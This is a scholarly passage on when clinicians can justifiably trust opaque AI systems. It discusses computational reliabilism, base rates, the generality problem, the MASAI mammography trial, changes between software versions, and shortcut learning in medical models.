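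Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations, which take far more steps than anyone could check. They hold that researchers are justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. To say what this means, they borrow an example of Goldman's about espresso. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had made today's cup by luck. In the same way, they compare two probabilities:

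P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable simulation) > P(next results are trustworthy, given an unreliable simulation that was right the first time by luck)

This inequality sets no threshold for belief. Suppose one espresso machine makes a good cup 40% of the time and another 5% of the time. A cup from the better machine is eight times as likely to be good, but most of its cups are still bad. Durán and Formanek avoid this result only because they also say that a reliable simulation is right most of the time. Goldman needed no threshold because he used the espresso example to show why reliability is worth having, but a doctor deciding whether to believe a network does need one.

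Being right "most of the time" is also a weak standard for medicine, and it ignores how serious the errors are. Durán credits Humphreys with pointing out that a system's errors can be too rare to affect its statistics and still be grave. A program that calculated 999 doses correctly and then calculated ten times the correct dose for the thousandth patient would be right 99.9% of the time.

### Four indicators of reliability

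Since nobody can follow every step of an opaque process, the evidence that it is reliable has to come from elsewhere. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such evidence, which Durán now calls reliability indicators:

- **Verification and validation:** verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
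- **Robustness analysis:** researchers build several different models and see whether they give the same result.
- **A history of successes and failures:** programmers reuse techniques that have worked and avoid those that have not.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall within a believable range.

Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness analysis with Marco Ajelli and colleagues' comparison of two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual Italians and their contacts, while the other divided the territory into cells and modelled travel between them. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak were close, although the second predicted 5% to 10% more infections. This suggests that the predicted timing did not depend on how finely the researchers had modelled people's contacts. But both simulations started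 from the same initial conditions, so comparing them could not have revealed a mistake in those conditions.

Durán and Jongsma apply the indicators to medicine using a hypothetical opaque system, dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses for different cancers. They argue that because dose-AI is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right, even if they do not know how the system arrived at it. Evidence of reliability might include a comparison with cases where the right answer is known, agreement with a second system built differently, and a pharmacist's judgement that the doses look sensible.

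Validating such a system is hard because a hospital's records show what dose each patient received and what happened next, but not what a different dose would have done. Developers could compare dose-AI's answers with the doses oncologists chose, but this would measure agreement with oncologists, who may have been wrong.

Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about whether establishing reliability requires transparency. They present computational reliabilism as a view that does not need transparency, partly because they think the methods for explaining opaque systems are themselves opaque. Yet they also propose transparency as a further indicator of reliability and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. Their position is easier to defend if transparency is useful but not necessary, in the way that biologists find partial knowledge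 of how AlphaFold2 works useful.

Durán and Formanek say that the indicators differ in strength, but offer no way to measure how much each one counts. They generally rank verification and validation above expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic. In climate science they reverse this order, because validation data are scarce.

Durán and Formanek also depart from Goldman by requiring reasons for trusting a verification procedure, because scientists in practice ask for them. Goldman required methods to be reliable, but he did not require people to show that they are. But a hospital committee that asks why it should trust a validation study can then ask why it should trust the statistics in the study. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of questions ends.

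### Durán's version for machine learning

In a 2026 chapter, Durán extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, including neural networks. He sets out two definitions of justification. The internalist definition requires a person to see how an output was produced. Durán adopts the externalist definition, under which a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it.

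The words "if and only if" make this definition stronger than the 2018 version, in which Durán and Formanek said that reliability was sufficient for justification but not that it was necessary. Taken literally, the new definition implies that a doctor who confirmed an unreliable network's diagnosis with a biopsy would still not be justified in believing it. Durán presumably means the definition to cover only beliefs based on the output alone.

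He also stresses that reliability is a propensity, not just a track record. A system is reliable if it would usually be right across an appropriate range of cases, including new ones. A network that has been right about 50 patients may have been lucky, or all 50 may have been easy cases. People cannot observe a propensity directly, so they have to infer it from indicators. Durán now sorts these into three types.

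Indicators of technical performance include accuracy, error rates, and how a system handles data and faults. One example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested it poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to protect patients when the software failed. Anyone could have recognised these signs of unreliability without following the software's calculations.

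Another type of evidence concerns scientific practice, meaning how far the system incorporates a field's theories, concepts and expertise. BenevolentAI, which identified baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, drew on known relations between genes, drugs and diseases. Durán imagines a version that used none of this knowledge and proposed the same drug after finding patterns in data. He thinks researchers should not accept its suggestion until they have related it to what they know about the disease and run some clinical trials.

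Durán calls the remaining type the social construction of reliability, meaning the debates in which a community decides whether to accept a system and its results. After BenevolentAI's users announced baricitinib, a critic warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses. The users largely accepted the concern and the limits it placed on the system's advice, and laboratory tests of the drug continued. The debate influenced how much evidence people demanded and which errors they would tolerate, although it could not make the drug work.

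Durán does not think any one type of indicator is sufficient, but *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) points out that he says less about how an indicator contributes to reliability. A large test measures a system's errors directly, whereas an expert's approval is evidence only if experts tend to notice when such a system is wrong. People cannot tell how much confidence an indicator should give them unless they know how it is connected with true outputs.

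### The classifier that was said to recognise criminals

Durán's main example of high performance without justified belief is the network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained to sort identity photographs into criminal and non-criminal. He reports its score of 0.954 as its accuracy and concludes that it classified about 95% of the faces correctly. Wu and Zhang (2016) give its accuracy as 89.51%. The 0.954 is the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, which equals the probability that the network scores a random photograph from the criminal group higher than a random one from the non-criminal group.

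The two measures can differ widely. If every photograph in the criminal group scored 0.4 and every other photograph scored 0.2, the area would be a perfect 1, but a program that labelled people criminal only above a score of 0.5 would miss everyone in the criminal group. Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. Of the 1,856 photographs, 1,126 showed non-criminals, so a program that always answered "non-criminal" would have been right 61% of the time. The correct figure of 89.51% is still high, and Durán's argument does not depend on the difference.

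Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, explain how the network could score so well without detecting criminality. Wu and Zhang had collected the non-criminals' photographs from the internet, while the criminals' photographs came from the police. Any consistent difference between the two sources would have let the network sort the photographs without learning anything about criminals. Such a difference would be a shortcut, computer scientists' term for a pattern that predicts the right answer in the data but is unrelated to the question being studied.

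Wu and Zhang had tried to rule this out. They cropped the photographs to the face, removed traces of image compression and added random noise to hide differences between cameras. With visible noise, the network's accuracy fell to about 77%, still well above the baseline. But these steps could not remove every difference, and Wu and Zhang later acknowledged that they could not control for social and economic status. Their test with random labels could not have exposed the problem either, because shuffling the labels broke the link between label and source as well as the link between label and criminal record.

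Bowyer and colleagues also object to the labels. They imagine five photographs of one man, taken before he thinks of committing a crime, after he decides to commit one, after he commits it, during his prison sentence and after his release. A developer has to decide which photographs show a criminal face. If the label changes between two photographs, the developer must suppose that a plan, a crime or a conviction alters a man's features. If all five get the same label, he must have had a criminal's face before he did anything wrong.

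Durán takes the case to show that performance alone does not justify belief, because the classifier ignored what psychologists, lawyers and social scientists know about crime. But a critic can reject its outputs for the simpler reason that nobody had shown it to be reliable at the task its makers described. The test showed that it could sort these photographs, but not that it could recognise criminals anywhere else.

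A harder case would be a classifier that stayed accurate on new photographs from a single source, in many countries and for many years, while nobody could say why. Durán would still reject its outputs. Yet whether a man has a criminal conviction is a matter of fact, and by Durán's definition a person is justified in believing the outputs of a reliable system. A long enough record of success could outweigh the lack of any theory if indicators are only evidence of reliability. But if a link to theory is required in its own right, reliability is not enough for justification. Doctors have treated theory as evidence rather than a requirement, since they accepted lithium on the strength of trials without knowing how it worked. They would have good reason to ask for much more evidence before accepting a claim that conflicts with so much else they know.

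### How prevalence changes what a positive result means

Wu and Zhang themselves showed that a high score would not make a positive result believable. In reply to their critics, they assumed that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and that 0.36% of men are criminals. Out of 100,000 men, it would flag about 320 criminals and 6,975 others, so a flagged man would have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. They gave this as a reason against any practical use of their method.

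The same arithmetic applies to medical tests. A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose a hospital uses an opaque system with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on 10,000 people.

| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct positive results | 900 | 90 |
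| People without the disease | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False positive results | 450 | 495 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 67% | 15% |

The system is the same in both columns. A doctor in a specialist clinic, where one patient in ten has the disease, can reasonably believe that a patient with a positive result is probably ill, while a doctor who uses the system to screen the general population should believe that such a patient is probably healthy. To correct for this difference, both doctors need to know how common the disease is among their patients, but not how the system works. The correction also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places. They may differ, because people with the disease in a screening programme often have it in an earlier and milder form, which is harder to detect.

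### Reliable over which class of cases?

Changes in prevalence are one instance of what philosophers call the generality problem. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that a theory that appeals to reliable processes must clearly specify those processes. Any belief results from many types of process at once, and each type may have a different success rate. In an example from PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism*, someone's belief that she is looking at a computer comes from vision, from vision in good conditions, and from vision in good conditions at that place and time.

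The accuracy figure that applies to Mary depends on which women she is grouped with. Suppose researchers test her network on 1,000 women and it is right for 950 of them (95%). It is right for only 60 of the 100 women with a rare type of tumour (60%), and for 890 of the other 900 (about 99%). If Mary has the rare tumour, 60% seems more relevant than 95%. But she is also over 60 and had her scan on an older machine, and perhaps only three women in the test matched her in all these ways. If the group is narrowed to Mary alone, the network's accuracy is either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which.

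One reply is to settle for local reliability. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan describe a proposal by the philosopher Buijsman that an output must come from a process that is reliable across a range of similar circumstances, wide enough that the system is not right by accident. Durán also accepts that a system may be reliable in one place but not in another. He cites Watson for Oncology, whose advice matched local doctors' best judgement in only a fraction of cases in South Korea and Denmark.

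Local reliability is a sensible aim, but someone has to decide which circumstances are similar. A doctor might think two scans are alike because the tumours have the same size and shape, but the network may respond to a difference in image contrast that she has not noticed. This problem exists for every method, but opacity makes it harder to solve. The doctor could read off which facts affect the simple risk score, whereas she has to find out by experiment which differences affect an opaque network's output, and she can test only those that someone has thought of.

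### What a test can guarantee

Under certain conditions, researchers can use statistics to work out precisely how much a test of a network establishes, without looking inside the network. Suppose a network's true accuracy in some population is 95%, and researchers test it on 1,000 people chosen at random from that population. In about 95 out of 100 such tests, the measured accuracy will fall within 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy.

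Grote and colleagues emphasise two conditions. First, the developers must not have used the test cases to choose the network. If they try 20 versions on the same cases and keep the one with the best score, that score will probably overstate how well the network performs. Second, the future cases must come from the same population as the test cases. Otherwise, the calculation provides no guarantee, however large the test was.

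A perfect score shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose a system makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make it even less likely. The researchers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system fails at most about once in 1,000 cases. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

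That limit applies only to the population from which the trials came. If 1% of the trials involved people with a rare tumour, there were only 30 such people, and 30 successes are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10% among them. The trials must also be independent. Ten scans from each of 300 patients provide less evidence than one scan from each of 3,000 patients, because a feature of one patient that causes the system to make an error could do so on all ten of her scans.

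### Can a track record be enough?

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that a track record alone cannot justify the belief that a deep network is reliable. Training can produce many networks that score equally well on a test but behave differently in use. For example, two networks might both be right about 95% of scans, one because it responds to the shape of the tumour and the other because it also responds to the scanner's settings. Nobody would notice the difference until the hospital bought a new scanner. In many fields, extreme cases are also more common than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test will miss many of them. Because the networks are opaque, scientists usually cannot inspect them to find out which will remain reliable.

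A critic might answer that people have long relied on instruments whose track record was the only evidence for them. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody yet understood the optics. Duede replies that a stable physical process connected the telescope's image with the sky, and once astronomers had found by experiment where the instrument worked, they could rely on that process without understanding it. Scientists know the principles behind a simulation's calculations, and other specialists can examine an expert's reasons. He thinks users of a neural network have none of these grounds for belief.

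The physical process matters because it lets people draw conclusions about cases they haven't tested. A mercury thermometer that is right at 20 degrees and at 30 degrees will almost certainly be right at 25, because mercury expands smoothly. A network that is right about two similar scans may still be wrong about a third that resembles both. As Grote and colleagues note, an attacker can cause a grave error by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. A thousand successes therefore support fewer conclusions about untested cases for a network than for a thermometer.

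*AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson, 2025), however, defends the philosopher Baron's claim that people can appropriately trust AI systems nobody can explain if they have a sound inductive basis, such as a good track record. Whether a record provides a sound basis depends on how people obtained it. A single test on one hospital's past patients is open to all of Duede's objections. The record would be much stronger if the system had made its predictions before anyone knew the outcomes, in many hospitals and over several years. Such a record would include new scanners and unusual patients, so it would probably expose the network that relied on the scanner's settings.

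Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep networks. He expects part of the justification to come from methods that probe a network by experiment, which computational reliabilists could add to their list of indicators. Computational reliabilism never relied on a track record alone, but his argument does count against a hospital that cites only a single accuracy figure.

### Who has to know that the system is reliable?

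Suppose Mary's network is reliable, but her doctor has never seen any evidence of this and believes whatever appears on the screen. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour used a similar case to object to process reliabilism. He imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such a power exists. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. It seems unreasonable for him to hold this belief, even though a reliable process produced it.

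One of several reliabilist replies, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people judge a belief by whether the process behind it is on their mental list of processes with a good record. Norman's belief seems unjustified to most people because clairvoyance is not on their lists and resembles powers they have learned to distrust. The reply also suggests what Mary's doctor lacks, since a new medical system can be added to such a list only if someone has checked it.

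Under Durán's definition, read literally, the doctor is justified as long as the network is in fact reliable. The earlier requirement that researchers give reasons for trusting their methods gives a better answer, because it makes justification depend on evidence that someone has. The doctor can rely on a regulator or a hospital committee to assess that evidence, as he does with drugs, but somebody must have assessed it.

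### Deliberation about the indicators

The committee's task would involve a good deal of argument. Suppose it has to choose between two networks. One was correct for 96% of 10,000 past patients, all from a single hospital, and uses hundreds of inputs that no oncologist would have selected. The other was correct for 92% of 4,000 patients from five hospitals and uses inputs that oncologists already consider important. One member prefers the higher score. Another points out that the committee's own hospital is unlike any of the hospitals in either test. A third asks whether the two groups of patients were equally ill, since easier cases would raise a network's score.

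Computational reliabilism does not determine which network the committee should choose. Durán acknowledges that indicators can conflict and that he has not settled which are relevant, which take precedence or how much weight each should have. A formula could not settle these questions unless people first agreed on it. The members have to scrutinize the system deliberatively, which means asking for reasons, raising objections and being willing to change the verdict.

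This means that evidence of reliability cannot replace deliberation altogether. Durán can accept this without giving up computational reliabilism, because he counts scientific debate, such as the committee's discussion, among his indicators of reliability. With such evidence, people deliberate about the system rather than each output, so a committee that meets once can spare thousands of doctors from having the same argument about every patient.

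Grote and colleagues worry that computational reliabilism may presuppose the grounds for trust it is meant to provide. It relies on experts and a field's established standards to decide whether a system deserves trust, but AI can unsettle those standards. Judges, for instance, disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate of risk. If oncologists trust a network because the hospital approved it, and the hospital approved it because oncologists trust it, their agreement adds no evidence that the network is reliable.

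*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that reliability gives people "defeasible" reasons to use an output in further deliberation, meaning reasons that new information can override. Mary's doctor should reject the network's ranking if he learns that someone entered another woman's test results, and he should doubt it if Mary has a condition that no one in the test population had. He can discover either problem without understanding the network, but he cannot discover that it gave her age far too much weight, which would also be a reason to reject the ranking.

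So when Mary asks why the hormonal treatment ranks so low, evidence of reliability lets her doctor explain only why he believes the ranking. She or anyone else can challenge that explanation, and if the evidence is good and covers women like her, his belief is justified. But neither of them learns what about her case makes the treatment unpromising.

### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting comes closer than medicine to meeting the conditions that make a track record convincing. Traditional hurricane models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. Newer AI models learn from past weather, and nobody can find a rule for how storms move by reading the models' weights. But every forecast of a storm's path states where its centre will be at a certain time, and within days everyone can see how many miles off it was. Forecasters can compare the AI models with the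 traditional ones on the same storms.

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, including one that Google DeepMind built. The center's forecasters weigh that model's predictions against those of other models and then issue their own official forecast. They also publish their reasoning, which other meteorologists can criticise.

The center also scores its official forecasts against what the storms did, which shows whether the forecasters' judgement improves on the model. Suppose that over a season the official five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 200 miles, and the model's by 140. The forecasters would have done better, on average, to follow the model.

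A model's lead in forecasting storm paths over one season could be partly luck, because a season has few storms and successive forecasts of the same storm are not independent trials. If the lead lasted for several seasons, forecasters would have good reason to defer to the model more often on a storm's path, even though nobody can explain its predictions. They would have less reason to defer for a storm unlike any in the record. Deliberation remains useful for recognising such storms, and if forecasters overrule the model, they will soon see from the storm's path whether they were right.

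Doctors rarely get such clear feedback. A hurricane takes the same path whatever the forecasters predict, so they can score every model on every storm. Mary's doctor will see how she does after the treatment she chooses, but he cannot see how she would have done after the others.

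## What can clinical trials and monitoring establish about an opaque system?

Researchers can supply some of the feedback that Mary's doctor lacks by running a randomised trial. By comparing groups of patients, they can show that an opaque system helps people on average, even if nobody knows how it works. But the result also depends on the patients, the doctors and the version of the software. To judge whether the result will hold in another hospital or after an update, people have to work out what produced it.

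### Benefit without a mechanism

Suppose researchers want to know whether Mary's network helps women survive breast cancer. Each woman has two possible outcomes: *Y*₁ if her doctor sees the network's ranking, and *Y*₀ if he does not. The benefit to her is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, but only one of the two outcomes happens. If a computer randomly chooses which women's doctors see the ranking, the two groups will differ only by chance in age, type of tumour and everything else that could affect survival. The difference between their average outcomes is then an estimate of the average of *Y*₁ − *Y*₀. Researchers can calculate it without understanding the network, which is why London could point to trials as medicine's way of coping with drugs that nobody can explain.

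Without random assignment, such a difference is much harder to interpret. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of TREWS, a system that warns doctors about sepsis, in 6,877 patients at five hospitals. When clinicians confirmed the warning within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for other differences between patients. The warnings may have saved lives, but clinicians may also have responded faster on well-staffed wards, where patients would have done better anyway. The researchers could adjust only for recorded differences.

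Even a perfect trial can't show whether the ranking helps or harms a particular woman. Suppose that for every 100 women whose doctors see the ranking, 20 survive who would otherwise have died, and 10 die who would otherwise have survived. The trial would show a net gain of 10 lives, just as it would if the ranking saved 10 women and harmed nobody. Researchers can find a subgroup that does badly only if they think to check it and it contains enough women. A trial could therefore give Mary's doctor a good reason to consult the network without showing whether its advice is right for her.

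### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening shows how much researchers can learn in this way. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, a commercial system first scored each mammogram for its risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each mammogram, and a second read only those with the highest scores. As Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard screening. It also reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%.

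Finding more cancers does not necessarily help anyone, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as their main outcome. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years. They tend to be aggressive, so a better screening method should leave fewer of them.

Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) give the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported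 screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20%, which they did. Lund University announced 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93) in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The trial also found that AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% for standard screening, while both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Together with the counts of interval cancers, these percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard-screening group. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards, which makes about 65 more in total. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group had that many more cancers to begin with. Without AI, many of the extra cancers would probably have been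 found after the two years, or never.

Finding the extra cancers early may save lives if they would have come to light later, but if they never would have, the women were treated unnecessarily. An expert panel argues in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the benefit is probably real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This argument relies on knowledge of how tumours develop, and it is not conclusive because some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to do harm. The trial could not settle the question because, as Sánchez points out, none of its analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

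### Learning ensembles

A hospital outside Sweden has to decide how far the MASAI results apply to it. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Emanuele Ratti and Lena Zuchowski propose a way to organise the information it would need. They start from an account of drug development by London and Jonathan Kimmelman, who hold that a molecule helps only at certain doses, in certain patients and for certain purposes, so it is not a treatment on its own. Drug researchers vary these conditions from trial to trial until they know where the molecule works and where it doesn't. London and Kimmelman call the resulting body of information an "intervention ensemble".

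Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to assemble a "learning ensemble" for each AI system. The ensemble has three dimensions, and the table shows how they apply to the system in the MASAI trial.

| Dimension | What it covers | The system in the MASAI trial | Questions for another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries of reliability | The data, equipment and users for which the system works | Women in the Swedish screening programme; breast radiologists as users | Are our patients, scanners and radiologists similar? |
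| Performance | Measures of accuracy, results for subgroups, and reasons for choosing those measures | 80.5% of cancers caught; 98.5% of healthy women cleared; better detection across ages and breast densities | Do we want the same balance between missed cancers and false alarms? |
| Function | What the system produces, and what people hope to achieve with it | Risk scores and marks, which decide how many radiologists read a mammogram and help them find cancers | Will we use the scores for the same purpose? |

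Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish "ensemble-reliability", a system's tendency to give adequate outputs in its original setting, from "use-reliability", its tendency to do so in a new one. The MASAI trial provides strong evidence of ensemble-reliability but less of use-reliability, for instance in a hospital where only one radiologist reads each mammogram. The trial compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, so it did not measure how much the system would help a radiologist reading alone. It also did not test letting the system clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist.

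Evidence from other countries is encouraging but weaker. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and that detection in the Danish national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI. Neither comparison was randomised. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of how well AI alone separates cancers from healthy cases. The average score was 0.89, where chance is 0.5, but a new study could plausibly find anything from 0.73 to 0.96. Study year and design did not explain the variation, so the review advises each programme to test a system locally before relying on it.

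Some items in a learning ensemble, such as good results on data from many hospitals, give people reason to think that a system works. Others show that its developers have avoided a known type of failure, such as poor-quality training data. Ratti and Zuchowski argue that such information lets people manage the risks of opacity without removing it, and they call transparency redundant. "Redundant" seems too strong, because a checklist of known failures cannot include a failure that nobody has seen yet. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) considers opacity a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a system will work in new settings. He favours models that people can follow from the start.

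### When the software changes

Unlike a drug molecule, software often changes after its trial. The MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of the AI system Transpara. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results appeared. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms from 2009 to 2018, for which they already knew who had developed cancer.

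The new version was better overall. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at these screenings, the old version gave 642 the top score of 10, and the new one gave it to 689. Fifty-eight cancers rose to 10, but 11 fell below it. In the MASAI trial, only mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists, so under that rule only one radiologist would have read the mammograms of those 11 cancers after the update. Both radiologists had found three of the 11 at least moderately suspicious. Among 200 interval cancers, 23 rose to 10 and 24 fell below it.

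Larsen and colleagues found nothing obvious in the type or appearance of the tumours to explain the higher scores, and they were surprised that any cancers scored lower after an update. Radiologists can only compare the outputs, but they would know which cases to watch if developers could say what had changed in how the system scored mammograms.

Nobody can repeat a trial like MASAI for every update, because its final results came almost five years after the first woman was screened. Running a new version on stored mammograms is much quicker, but it does not show how radiologists will respond to the new scores. In one such test, the new version gave the top score to 963 of the 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, compared with 774 for the old version. A second reader might dismiss many of these false alarms, or the high scores might make both readers more suspicious.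 A hospital would have to monitor recalls after the update to find out.

### Doctors as part of the experiment

A trial of a diagnostic system also tests the doctors who use it. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) examined the seven completed trials of AI in real clinical settings that a recent commentary had listed. Many had large numbers of patients, but five had only four to eight doctors. With so few doctors, random assignment can easily leave the groups unequal. If researchers randomly assign three senior and three junior doctors to two groups of three, they cannot divide the seniors evenly, and one time in ten all three seniors end up in the same group.

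Such an imbalance matters because experience affects how doctors respond to a system. In a study of skin cancer diagnosis by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues, less experienced dermatologists often accepted AI advice that contradicted them and benefited considerably, while experienced ones benefited only slightly. When experienced dermatologists had been confident but changed their minds, the change tended to be for the worse. A trial with mostly junior doctors could therefore overestimate the benefit for a hospital staffed by specialists. Genin and Grote recommend randomising each doctor's patients individually, so that every doctor works both with and without the system and researchers can compare her results under the two conditions.

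Doctors who know that researchers are comparing them with an AI system may also try harder. Methodologists call this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American legend who worked himself to death racing a steam drill. To guard against it, Pu Wang and colleagues tried to hide from endoscopists whether an AI system was helping them look for polyps in the bowel. In the control group, a sham system drew boxes around bubbles, faeces and wrinkled tissue. An observer watched a separate screen and pointed out the boxes with a laser. Genin and Grote object that this compared AI assistance with deliberate distraction, which would exaggerate the AI's benefit. They suggest having a person in another room produce the control group's alerts and adding a third group that receives no help.

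Their other main worry is that a trial may measure the wrong outcome. Wang's system helped endoscopists find more polyps, but many were tiny, and it is debatable whether removing these prevents cancer. The same difficulty arose in the MASAI trial when the researchers chose to count interval cancers. The data alone could not determine which outcome mattered in either case, so people had to reason about how a finding would lead to treatment and how the treatment would affect the patient.

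Trials of language models show that results can depend heavily on the doctor. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians working through written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, but a higher score for the model alone would not explain why physicians with access to GPT-4 scored so far below it.

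The physicians may have ignored the model's good suggestions or asked it poor questions. The researchers may also have given the model clearer instructions when testing it alone. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the scores do not show which is right. Telling physicians to defer to the model would be risky, because in another trial wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Genin and Grote argue that researchers should look for the "institutional and procedural pathway" by which a system changes physicians' decisions, much as drug researchers look for a biological one. This means watching and interviewing physicians as well as counting outcomes.

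### What happens to doctors' skills

Most trials compare doctors with and without AI at about the same time, so they can miss slow changes in the doctors. In a 685-patient trial by Alessandro Repici and colleagues, endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when an AI system helped them and in 40.4% when it did not. The trial did not measure how often they would find adenomas without the system after months of relying on it.

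In a 2025 study at four Polish centres, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share of patients in whom endoscopists found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The endoscopists may have grown used to relying on the AI to point things out. But patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the fall could also have occurred because the later patients were healthier and had fewer adenomas to find. Sánchez classes the result as a signal that needs further testing, not as a demonstrated effect.

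If the effect is real, trials that compare each doctor's results with and without AI can overstate its benefit. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 28% of patients before they use AI. After a year, they find them in 30% with the system but only 22% without it. A trial at that point would show a gain of 8 percentage points, although the system has raised detection by only 2 from the original rate. Genin and Grote also recommend long trials, because doctors need time to get used to a new system. The two recommendations conflict if long use changes how doctors work without the system.

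Researchers could avoid the problem by randomly assigning whole clinics to work with or without AI for a year, then testing all the endoscopists without it. Only someone who already suspected that AI might weaken endoscopists' skills would think of that design.

### Shortcuts in X-rays and records

A system can give correct answers for the wrong reason, and some of these failures appear only when researchers change the data. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks that appeared highly accurate at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Developers had often taken the X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of other patients from another. A network could therefore do well by learning to tell the collections apart, as with the photographs of supposed criminals. Testing it on more images from the same collections would not have revealed this.

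When DeGrave and his colleagues tested networks on X-rays from other hospitals, the networks' accuracy fell sharply. The drop revealed a problem but not its cause. The researchers then used programs that highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's output. The highlighted parts included the letters that radiographers place beside the body to mark left and right. Ratti and Zuchowski quote the researchers' conclusion that the networks' cues probably reflected differences in "patient positioning and radiographic projection". The highlighting helped because the researchers knew that such a letter is not a sign of lung disease.

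Knowledge of the subject also exposed an error in cancer research. In 2020 Gregory Poore and colleagues reported that machine learning could distinguish tumours from normal tissue with 95% to 100% accuracy, using traces of microbes in their DNA data. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* describes how Abraham Gihawi and colleagues showed in 2023 that the result was invalid. Some of the microbes live only in extreme environments, and nobody had found them in people. Much of the supposedly microbial DNA was probably human. Databases of microbes are known to contain mislabelled human sequences, and tumour DNA has so many mutations that a program may not recognise it as human.

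A pattern in the data can be real and still be dangerous to use. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a system that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. These patients did die less often in the hospital records, because doctors treated them so intensively. More testing on similar records would only have confirmed the prediction. But if a hospital had used the system to decide who needed urgent care, it might have withheld the treatment that was keeping these patients alive.

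Ratti and Zuchowski treat this as a failure of function. The system predicted deaths under existing treatment, but the hospital needed to know who would be in danger without it. A randomised trial might have revealed the harm, but only after some patients had suffered it. Asking why asthma appeared to protect people could have prevented the harm.

### Monitoring sepsis alerts

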